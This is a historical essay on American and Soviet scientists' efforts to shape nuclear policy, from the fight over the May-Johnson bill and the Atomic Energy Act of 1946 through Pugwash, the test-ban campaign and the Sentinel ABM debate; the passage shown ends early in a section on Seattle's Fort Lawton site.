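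The commission could declare any information secret at its source, and breaking its security rules could bring up to ten years in prison. The fine was $10,000 according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021) but $100,000 according to Drueding. Drueding also gives a maximum of thirty years in prison for passing on information with intent to endanger American interests.

May's committee at first held a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Secretary of War Robert Patterson and General Groves spoke for the bill. So did Bush and Conant, who now testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*.

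### Why the younger scientists broke with Oppenheimer

Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the time of the hearing, and the laboratory's scientists met that evening to discuss it. Herbert Anderson, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, wrote home that people there expected the administrator to be an Army man and his deputy a Navy man. The part-time commissioners, who had other jobs, would leave most decisions to those two. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a clause requiring the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed added to the suspicion. Anderson also wrote that his confidence in Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi "is shaken", and guessed that the War Department had duped them.

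On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release that called the bill "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration". They wanted a law soon so that research could resume, and Oppenheimer thought the United States needed domestic legislation before it could negotiate with other countries. They had also worked closely with the Army for years and trusted it more than their juniors did. A rumour at the time held that Groves had described the bill to them orally without mentioning the possible military role. Drueding found no evidence for this, though she thinks their later behaviour fits it. Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He meant that a wise commission would have a free hand, but the bill's opponents objected to giving a commission that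 much freedom.

Compton had not signed the telegram, and he criticised the bill's security provisions before May's committee. He still disliked the younger scientists' methods, and complained privately that they had confused the issue by taking their views to congressmen.

Drueding concludes that the people who had lived under the strictest secrecy during the war opposed the bill most. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Army had enforced compartmentalisation strictly, and scientists there feared that the bill would make it permanent. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists be free to discuss their findings with one another. Many scientists there believed him when he said that he was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm. As late as 16 October, Willy Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos association, wrote to Chicago that there was "no unanimity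 of opinion here yet". Secrecy is a convincing explanation, although scientists at Chicago had also organised a report and a petition that summer, and officials had disregarded both.

The opponents objected to more than the bill's effect on their working conditions. The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations argued that a commission with these secrecy powers could keep its own mistakes secret, which would make it almost immune to criticism. Howard Curtis, an Oak Ridge physicist, said that a foreign scientist who read the bill would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way". The bill also made no provision for an international agreement, which most of the opponents wanted more than anything else.

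### The campaign in Washington

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed associations soon after Hiroshima but stayed publicly silent for two months at the War Department's request. The bill led them to speak out. By 15 October several of them were working from an informal headquarters at the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon protested that one day of hearings was an abuse, and May agreed to a second day, on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson told his committee that the bill's restrictions would keep young scientists out of atomic research. This was the closest they came to a threat, and it was believable because physicists were scarce in 1945.

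By the end of October, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington and to meet senators three times a week. Their delegates founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Drueding dates the founding meeting to 31 October, but FAS's *Our History* gives November. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that month were 35 or older. The federation had little money. Its office was small and had one secretary, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and volunteers did most of the work. FAS reports nearly 2,500 members by 1948. Even in 1969, its annual budget was about $7,000.

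Almost nobody in Washington understood the bomb, and von Hippel writes that members of Congress and reporters were eager to meet the delegates, the young people who had built it. The delegates' slogan, which Garisto quotes, summarized the Franck Report's argument for international control: "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!"

The movement also tried to reach the public. In December 1945 the Chicago group began the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, edited by Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. Movement scientists lectured, gave radio interviews and wrote a book, *One World or None*. From 1946 Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the cause. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large trade-union federation, supported civilian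 control. Unlike the scientists, these groups had members in many congressional districts.

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. The National WWII Museum attributes his change of mind to the testimony, the public outcry and an analysis by John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. Snyder objected that the bill did too little for research into peaceful uses, an objection the scientists had been making for six weeks.

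The scientists have a strong claim to credit for stopping the bill, because the president, the War Department and three famous physicists had all backed it in early October. But they also had luck and help. The Congressional Record (1945) for 3 October shows that the Senate left Johnson's bill on the table instead of sending it to a committee, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan then held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. May's attempt to rush the hearings gave opponents a grievance anyone could understand. Brien McMahon of Connecticut, a first-term senator, needed an issue of his own, and *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes him as quick to see this one. The scientists probably could not have stopped the bill without such allies, but it is hard to see who else would have opposed it in time.

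### From McMahon's bill to the Act of 1946

McMahon chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, which spent November and December learning nuclear physics with Condon as its adviser. He introduced his own bill on 20 December. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists Groves's objections to it: the security provisions were weak, the military had too small a role, civilians would hold the weapons, and full-time posts would put off eminent people. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

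| Provision | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time civilian commissioners, appointed with the Senate's consent |
| Military role | Officers may serve as administrator and deputy | Very small | Military Liaison Committee; an officer heads the weapons division |
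| Materials and weapons | Commission has custody of ores, plants and stocks | Commission controls fissionable material and keeps the weapons | The same, but the president may order weapons delivered to the armed forces |
| Information | Commission may make any information secret | Supports the spread of scientific and technical information | "Restricted data" is secret unless the commission releases it |
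| Penalties | Up to 10 years in prison, or 30 with intent to endanger US interests | Groves considers the security provisions too weak | Up to 10 or 20 years, with life imprisonment or death for intent to injure the United States |

Most of the differences between McMahon's bill and the Act date from after February 1946, when Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, had exposed an atomic spy ring. According to Wellerstein, Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the leak badly damaged the campaign against secrecy, and opponents began to portray scientists who resisted changes to the bill as possible spies.

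Vandenberg, who had helped the scientists by delaying the first bill, proposed the amendment they most disliked, which created a committee of military officers to work alongside the commission. The March version let the committee review anything connected with the common defense and security, which could cover nearly everything in atomic energy. After the scientists and their allies protested, the Senate committee limited the officers' review to military applications. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the liaison committee could object to a commission decision and delay it by taking the matter to the Secretary of War or the Navy, who could appeal to the president, the only person who could overrule the commission.

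The secrecy provisions changed more. Wellerstein explains that the "restricted data" clause came out of several attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without making information inherently secret, but the final wording made new data "born classified". The House then added FBI investigations of everyone with access and penalties of death and life imprisonment, and both additions stayed in the final Act. Its maximum penalty was therefore harsher than that of the bill the scientists had defeated, which had a maximum sentence of thirty years.

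The scientists did better on the structure of the commission. The Act gave them a permanent way to advise it through a General Advisory Committee, whose nine members the president had to appoint from civilian life. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* judges that the law as a whole still embodied civilian control, because a civilian agency would manage both weapons and peaceful uses. That is fair, but the scientists had also asked for less secrecy.

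### Did the May-Johnson bill already provide for civilian control?

The slogan of civilian against military control exaggerated the difference between the rival bills. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* states that the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control. Even the July 1945 draft gave civilians five of the nine seats, and Drueding, who sympathises with the scientists, agrees that the bill was not an overt grab for power. According to the National WWII Museum, the two full-time posts were meant for civilians, and officers could fill them only in certain circumstances, such as a security threat, though Drueding mentions no such limit.

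The bill permitted military officers to fill both full-time posts and supervise the programme on behalf of commissioners who met occasionally. The Act replaced this administrator-led model with a full-time board and kept the weapons out of military hands. Under Truman, the commission held almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the armed forces might use the weapons prematurely.

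Civilian control was less secure than its supporters had hoped. From Eisenhower's presidency on, the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon, although the law on custody had not changed substantially. The civilian commission also adopted the Army's declassification system at its first meeting, in November 1946. In 1948 the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, sent the commission's chairman a furious letter. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, he accused the commission of avoiding anything that conservatives in Congress or the armed forces might dislike. The scientists had won civilian control of the programme, but they had much less influence over the commission's decisions.

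### The failure of international control

Most of the scientists saw domestic legislation as a step towards an agreement with the Soviet Union. In March 1946, a group under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, gave the State Department a plan close to what the scientists wanted. Oppenheimer supplied much of the technical reasoning. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect every plant that used much of it. Countries could use atomic energy peacefully but could not make weapons. The plan relied on physical control of materials instead of secrecy, as the Chicago scientists had recommended. Truman and Secretary of State James Byrnes did not much like it, but the State Department published it after a leak, and people took it for American policy.

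In June, Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman had chosen to lead the American delegation, presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan fixed punishments for violations in advance and removed the Security Council veto over them. It also let the United States keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building its own. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that each country then police itself without international inspectors. In July, during the talks, the US Navy and Army exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of the world's press. By September, Baruch was telling Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement.

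Oppenheimer and others thought that Baruch's changes had wrecked the plan. Wellerstein disagrees, arguing that later experience with arms control has vindicated many of Baruch's concerns about violations and inspection, and that no amount of good faith would have persuaded Stalin. Stalin was secretly building a bomb throughout the negotiations, and his first experimental reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946. A softer American proposal might have made the Cold War less tense, but it probably would not have opened Soviet industry to inspectors. Stalin also had to weigh what inspection would do to a closed society, which counts against the Franck committee's belief that mistrust was the only obstacle.

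The scientists had no leverage over him. They could lobby senators and persuade American voters, but neither group could get the Soviet Union to sign an agreement. Drueding calls international control the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue.

### Loss of influence, 1946–1954

Public interest faded after the Act passed, and pressure from anti-communists further damaged the movement. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, which the movement had set up to educate the public, dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied any political motive, but Drueding cites FBI documents showing that it wanted to remove possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement had growing trouble getting security clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Condon, by then head of the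 National Bureau of Standards, of associating with spies. Nobody ever proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

The movement also became more cautious. Internal memoranda told members to explicitly separate scientific facts from political opinions, as Compton had urged in 1945. By 1950 the movement had nearly ceased to function, for lack of money as well as political reasons. Klaus Fuchs's confession that year intensified the FBI surveillance that von Hippel describes.

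Some senior scientists still had official access through the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked it whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, because its power had no practical limit and using it would kill civilians on an enormous scale. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to first invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

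A majority of the commissioners also opposed the all-out effort. Supporters of the bomb, among them Edward Teller and the commissioner Lewis Strauss, replied that the Soviet Union would build it anyway and that the United States could not risk being second. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. His account is evidence against the hope that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint, but it doesn't settle whether the United States needed the weapon for its own security.

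The advisers of 1949 had far better access than the young delegates of 1945, but they lost. Because they had given their advice in secret, they could not take their case to newspapers, women's clubs or Congress as the Federation had done, and Truman could overrule them without a public backlash.

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition as an Army colonel in 1945, signed the letter of charges. The letter listed Oppenheimer's communist associations before and during the war, as well as his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commissioners upheld the decision by four to one.

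The commissioners denied that they were punishing Oppenheimer for his advice and instead cited defects of "character" and his "associations". Both words came from the clause on FBI investigations that the House had added to the scientists' own bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The denial is hard to accept in full, since his accusers had included the advice in the charges and Teller testified against him partly because of it. In 2022 the US Department of Energy, the commission's successor, vacated the decision on the ground that the commission had violated its own regulations.

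## Pugwash and the test-ban petition, 1955–1972

The atomic scientists had influenced Congress in 1946, but nothing they did in Washington changed Soviet policy. In the mid-1950s some of them began to meet Soviet colleagues in private, hoping that both sides would report the discussions to their governments. Others, led by the American chemist Linus Pauling, campaigned publicly against nuclear testing.

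An American test in March 1954 made both efforts urgent. The Bravo explosion at Bikini Atoll had a yield of 15 megatons, and the wind carried its fallout, or radioactive debris, in a direction nobody had predicted. According to von Hippel, the fallout contaminated the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. The United States covered up what had happened to the islanders. But the boat returned to Japan with a badly ill crew, one of whom died, and the news caused outrage around the world.

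### The manifesto and the first conference

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement on the danger of nuclear war, and Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped him recruit eminent scientists to sign it. Signing it was Albert Einstein's last public act. Russell presented the statement in London on 9 July 1955. Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) gives the venue as Caxton Hall, but *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) gives it as the Guildhall. Nine of the eleven signers had won Nobel prizes. The signers included both Russell, a firm anti-communist, and the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, but only the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld came from the Soviet bloc.

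*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. Its closing resolution urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Kraft and Sachse also read the manifesto as a demand to end the arms race and nuclear testing, though the resolution mentions neither. The signers could organise a conference themselves, but they depended on governments for everything else.

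Even arranging the conference took two years. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* reports that Russell addressed a preliminary meeting in London in August 1955 and that a Soviet delegation attended. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the conference, but The Caravan's *Editor's Pick* reports that the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising prevented a meeting planned for Delhi in December 1956. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for a conference in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia.

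Twenty-two scientists attended the conference in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union. The conference statement, which Thinkers Lodge (1957) reproduces, lists only twenty names, from ten nations including China, Poland and Japan. Several participants had worked on the Manhattan Project, among them Rotblat, Victor Weisskopf and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. Leo Szilard also attended, though his name is not on the list. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message.

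### Private talks and access to governments

From December 1957 a Continuing Committee ran the conferences. Its first five members included Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. It decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Kraft and Sachse describe meetings of three to five days at which participants discussed papers they had read in advance and were not allowed to tell outsiders who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for impromptu conversations and arranged concerts, picnics and walks. In *The First Pugwash*, Szilard valued the informal talks, where a man could respond with just a frown or a smile. Participants attended as individuals, in Rotblat's words "representing nobody but ourselves", but the organisers hoped they would discreetly pass on what they learned to their governments.

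When a diplomat argues that a weapon endangers both sides, the listener has to suspect a bargaining move. A scientist with no authority to negotiate can make the same argument, answer technical objections and admit doubts without committing a government to anything. A Soviet colleague who is convinced can then present the argument in Moscow as his own judgement. This works only if Soviet leaders trust him; otherwise they will dismiss the argument as American propaganda.

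The Soviet participants did have that trust. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), Rotblat recalled that Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the first Soviet delegation, and Mikhail Millionshchikov were very powerful. Both were vice-presidents of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had some responsibility for military research. Rotblat and Rabinowitch, by contrast, were outsiders at home. They could criticise policy openly but often had to rely on better-connected colleagues to reach officials. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": the Soviet system gave scientists less freedom to disagree, but gave those it trusted more direct access to the leadership.

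Western governments became more interested after the 1960 conference in Moscow, and people close to them, such as Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, began to attend. The organisers tried hard to look respectable. The American group refused further money from Eaton, whose friendship with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had become a liability, although other funders were wary of Pugwash. In the early 1960s the committee came to regard Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, even though Russell and Pauling had signed the manifesto that led to the conferences. All three became less involved, though Kraft and Sachse note that the reasons differed in each case.

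### Pauling, Sakharov and the fallout campaign

About half of the radioactivity from high-yield tests rose into the stratosphere and slowly fell over the whole planet, so people far from any test site had a personal reason to object. Starting in 1959, a community effort in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth. The teeth contained easily measurable levels of strontium-90, a nuclear fission product that has a half-life of 30 years and that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. Parents could understand this result, and campaigners did not need classified data to establish it.

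Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov both warned of a second danger, radioactive carbon-14. It forms when neutrons from nuclear explosions strike nitrogen in the atmosphere, and it has a half-life of about 5,600 years. They estimated that it would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness. The total is so large because a tiny added risk applies to everyone who lives over thousands of years.

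In 1957 Pauling started a scientists' appeal against nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and 11,000 scientists worldwide within a few months. (It also mistakenly lists Einstein, who died in 1955, among the early signers.) The campaign led the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee to subpoena Pauling in 1960 and ask whether communists had helped with his efforts.

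Unlike Pauling, Sakharov had access to the head of his government. At a 1961 meeting between Khrushchev and the leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme, he argued that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. Sakharov recalled Khrushchev replying that the tests would deter American threats, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Few people outside the programme knew of the exchange, so Khrushchev could reject the advice without political consequences. The Pugwash conferences did not stop the tests either. The Soviet Union had just resumed testing when participants met in Stowe, Vermont, that September, and Rotblat wrote that this "cast a deep shadow over the gathering".

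### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize the same year. Accounts differ on whether the treaty met all of his petition's demands. The Arms Control Association says the petition called for a complete ban on testing, which would make the treaty a partial success. Von Hippel says it called for an end to tests in the atmosphere, which the three signatories then stopped. China and France did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

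The fallout campaign can reasonably claim some credit for the treaty. The treaty stopped the tests that put strontium-90 in children's teeth but let weapons designers keep testing underground, as one would expect if leaders were responding more to public fear of fallout than to fear of the arms race. But the United States also wanted more on-site inspections of suspicious seismic events than the Soviet Union would accept, and leaving out underground tests let negotiators set that dispute aside. The missile crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement. The campaign probably made atmospheric testing politically harder for governments, but the evidence does not show that it decided the outcome.

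There is less evidence that Pugwash contributed to the 1963 test-ban treaty. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who credits the conferences with new ideas that influenced foreign policy around the treaty. But participants had hoped that scientists could help solve the problem of verification, and the treaty left the hardest part of that problem unsolved. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had another unofficial link in Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between them from October 1962 to August 1963.

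### Changing Moscow's mind on missile defense

The case for Pugwash is stronger on missile defense. American scientists had concluded that antiballistic missiles would weaken deterrence and feed the arms race. Nazarkin (2021) sums up the opposing view of Soviet officials in the early 1960s as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral", and the Soviet Union had already begun to build a defense around Moscow.

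Von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* that American scientists proposed a treaty limiting such systems when they spoke with Soviet colleagues in 1964. He says Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, then helped persuade their government.

Rani tests this account step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, drawing mainly on Evangelista's research. She finds strong evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the Americans' argument. He was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings, and two American scientists who had met him before and after credited those meetings with the change.

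Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences. At the Moscow conference in 1960, participants suggested a smaller American-Soviet study group on arms control. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had attended the first Pugwash conference, led the group's American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975 (Kubbig 1996, *Communicators in the Cold War*). Doty organised the meetings with Millionshchikov. The physicist Richard Garwin, who took part, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group sometimes met in the Presidium of the Soviet Academy. The same people could return to an argument over several years and get to know each other. *Time* reported that at the nineteenth Pugwash conference, Millionshchikov played Frisbee behind a Black Sea hotel with Marshall Shulman, an American specialist on Russia.

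It is harder to show that these scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964, and to others who decided arms policy. But according to Rani, there is very little evidence that they appealed to these leaders directly. The leaders did follow the discussions. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defense while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the disagreement caught the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of Doty's group.

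Millionshchikov himself made the most direct claim in September 1972, a few months after the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. In a draft report to the Academy's leadership on fifteen years of Pugwash, he credited the treaty and other agreements to these informal discussions, according to von Hippel. The draft is better evidence than a late memoir because he wrote it soon after the events and for colleagues who could question it. But he had played a leading part in the work and had an interest in calling it a success.

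Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1980s letter to the Federation of American Scientists in which a group of Soviet scientists similarly recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defenses would be futile and counterproductive. The letter supports the claim about scientists, but it too is a recollection, and the Soviet scientists wanted to hold the Americans to their old argument.

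Soviet leaders would also have heard the argument without Pugwash. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. As Nazarkin recounts from Dobrynin's memoirs, Foster suggested that both countries give up building major ABM systems, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. American officials kept making the case before and during the treaty negotiations. By June 1972 Kissinger was telling members of Congress that a limit on defenses reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive. But Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect this argument when it came from American officials, and less reason when it came from their own scientists.

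Soviet leaders may have had other motives for signing. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and may have already decided that their own missile defenses would never be much use. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely: either this pessimism was enough to make a treaty acceptable, or Soviet leaders were still hopeful about the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She still calls the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which is a stronger claim than even odds support.

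Kubbig is more confident and credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a "radical change" in Moscow's position. A more cautious reading is that the talks convinced some influential Soviet scientists, who probably helped their leaders accept a treaty those leaders already wanted for other reasons. Even if the talks were wholly responsible for the treaty, its direct effect on the arms race was small, according to Rani.

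### The price of access

Western critics called the participants naive or accused them of being communist stooges. The Soviet government chose its delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. It hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. Rani, citing Evangelista, notes that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.

Defenders can reply that a channel to the Soviet leadership needs people who report to it, and that debriefings were one way for American arguments to reach Moscow. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody can persuade a delegate who only repeats instructions. The disagreement between Soviet delegates in 1967 shows that they had some room to form their own views. Rani also finds that the government's control over the delegation had weakened by the time missile defense became an issue.

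Other critics thought Pugwash had asked for too little. Adams, who knew the organisation from the inside, said in *Reflections 1957-2003* that arms control was not disarmament and that it made nuclear weapons more acceptable. This criticism has some merit, since people who want officials to keep listening are likely to propose what officials might accept, and the treaties of 1963 and 1972 left both countries with large and growing arsenals. But Kraft and Sachse argue that Pugwash's leaders worked against governments as well as with them, and treated these compromises as necessary to keep both sides involved. A harsher public line might have driven out the Soviet members, and without them the conferences would have had no channel to Moscow.

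Historians still disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Many observers have thought such groups had negligible influence, a view Evangelista disputes in *Unarmed Forces*. A Physics Today review, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, calls his argument powerful but admits that such claims invite a charge of revisionism. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped, according to notes of a conversation with him published by Russian Peace and Democracy (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to research. The organisers also avoided putting sensitive matters on paper. The lack of documents is therefore only weak evidence against the participants' claims, but it also makes those claims hard to confirm.

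### The Nobel Peace Prize and later work

Eduard Shevardnadze, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, later wrote that the manifesto's call to "think in a new way" had inspired the Soviet government's new approach to security. In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. The prize reflects the organisation's reputation, but it is not evidence of what changed Soviet policy in 1972.

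The conferences continue. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* describes an international network that works to eliminate weapons of mass destruction by contributing scientific evidence to government policy and promoting dialogue across divides. In July 2026, the topics listed on the Pugwash website included AI and the effect of disruptive technologies on strategic stability.

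## The campaign against antiballistic missiles, 1967–1972

On 18 September 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the United States would build Sentinel, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system. American scientists were still warning Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would feed the arms race. Unlike the signers of the Szilárd petition, Sentinel's opponents could argue in public, and Congress had to approve money for the system every year.

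### Sentinel and its sites

McNamara had refused the Army's requests for an ABM system for years. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) explains that McNamara expected early equipment to become obsolete, thought other spending would save more American lives per dollar, and feared a race between offense and defense. President Johnson overruled McNamara, partly because Republicans might accuse the president during the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap." China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, so McNamara could present a limited system, Sentinel, as a defense against China. Time's *The ABM* recalls the joke that Sentinel really defended the country against American Republicans.

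Sentinel was meant mainly as a "thin" defense of the whole country against a Chinese attack, which planners expected to consist of 20 to 30 missiles, according to Time. It was also meant to stop a missile launched by accident and to give some protection to America's Minuteman nuclear missiles in their underground silos.

The system had two types of interceptor. Spartan had a range of about 400 miles and would meet incoming warheads above the atmosphere. Interceptors could not yet home in on a target precisely enough to do without a nuclear warhead, so Spartan carried one that was, by von Hippel's figure, about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Sprint was a short-range missile with very high acceleration that would attack warheads after they entered the atmosphere. In Sentinel, it was meant to protect the system's radars and the Minuteman fields.

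With that range, a Spartan base did not have to be close to the city it defended. But eight of the first ten areas the Army named for survey, in November 1967, were near large cities, including Boston, Chicago, Detroit, New York and Seattle. In *Stopping Sentinel*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974) argue that the only reason for such sites was to allow Sentinel to be enlarged later into a heavy defense of cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara had rejected that kind of defense as unworkable at any price, but he soon left the Pentagon, and the officials who took over the programme wanted to keep the option open.

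This suspicion was well founded. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a secret session in October 1968 that he considered Sentinel the foundation of a defense against Soviet missiles. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, Secretary of Defense under the new president, Richard Nixon, testified that Sentinel had been "ambiguous, at best" and potentially provocative. Laird had a reason to criticise Sentinel, because he was by then defending its replacement, but he was repeating its opponents' argument.

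### Garwin and Bethe's technical case

Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, had helped build the atomic bomb and had advised the government on strategic weapons ever since. He had opposed ABM deployment in private, but in June 1967, seeing the pressure on Johnson grow, he gave a public lecture about it in Wisconsin. After the Sentinel announcement he rewrote the lecture and got the Defense Department's permission to include previously classified material. He presented the new version in December at a scientific meeting where Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also advised the government, added further arguments. The publisher of *Scientific American* was in the audience and asked them for an article, which appeared in March 1968.

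Garwin and Bethe argued that any country able to build an intercontinental missile could also cheaply equip it to get past Sentinel. Above the atmosphere, no air slows light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a real warhead and can look the same on radar. Time also describes dummy warheads and chaff, masses of tiny metal strips.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China fires 25 missiles with one warhead each, and the defense has 100 Spartans, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The defenders can send four Spartans at every warhead. The chance that all four miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, so there is a 96 percent chance that no warhead gets through. Now suppose each missile also releases nine balloons. The radar tracks 250 objects, and the defenders can shoot at only 100 of them. Each warhead has a 40 percent chance of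 being shot at and a 32 percent chance of being destroyed, so about 17 of the 25 get through. The defenders would need 900 more Spartans to offset the 225 balloons and restore their earlier odds.

A defender might destroy several objects at once with one large nuclear explosion, though the attacker can spread them out. Balloons also slow down sharply when they reach the atmosphere, while the heavy warheads do not, so a Sprint crew could tell them apart. But Sprint protected only a small area around its base, and Spinardi cites an estimate that the country had about 200 major urban areas to defend.

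Another countermeasure was blackout. A nuclear explosion at high altitude, including one of the defender's own, can temporarily block radar across part of the sky. An attacker could set off one warhead early and send the rest through behind it. Blackout was a particular threat because each site depended on a single large radar to guide its interceptors.

Supporters of Sentinel did not claim that it would stop a heavy Soviet attack, but they assumed that China's first missiles would be too primitive to carry countermeasures. Garwin and Bethe replied that the Chinese, unlike the Americans and Soviets before them, would design their missiles knowing that a defense existed. Nobody could test this forecast in 1968, because China had no intercontinental missiles. The technical case against a defense aimed at Soviet missiles was therefore stronger than the case against the thin defense that McNamara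 had announced.

Legislators used the article. At a House briefing in January 1969, Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois read passages by Bethe aloud and quoted McNamara from the same issue (House Committee on Appropriations, *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, 1969). But Yates had come because the Army wanted to put a missile base outside Chicago.

### Seattle: the park and the missile site

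Seattle had planned for years to turn Fort Lawton, an old Army post in a heavily populated district, into a park. In April 1967 the Army stopped transferring the land to the city. The mayor and residents who wanted the park were the first to object, before anyone knew what the Army planned to put there.

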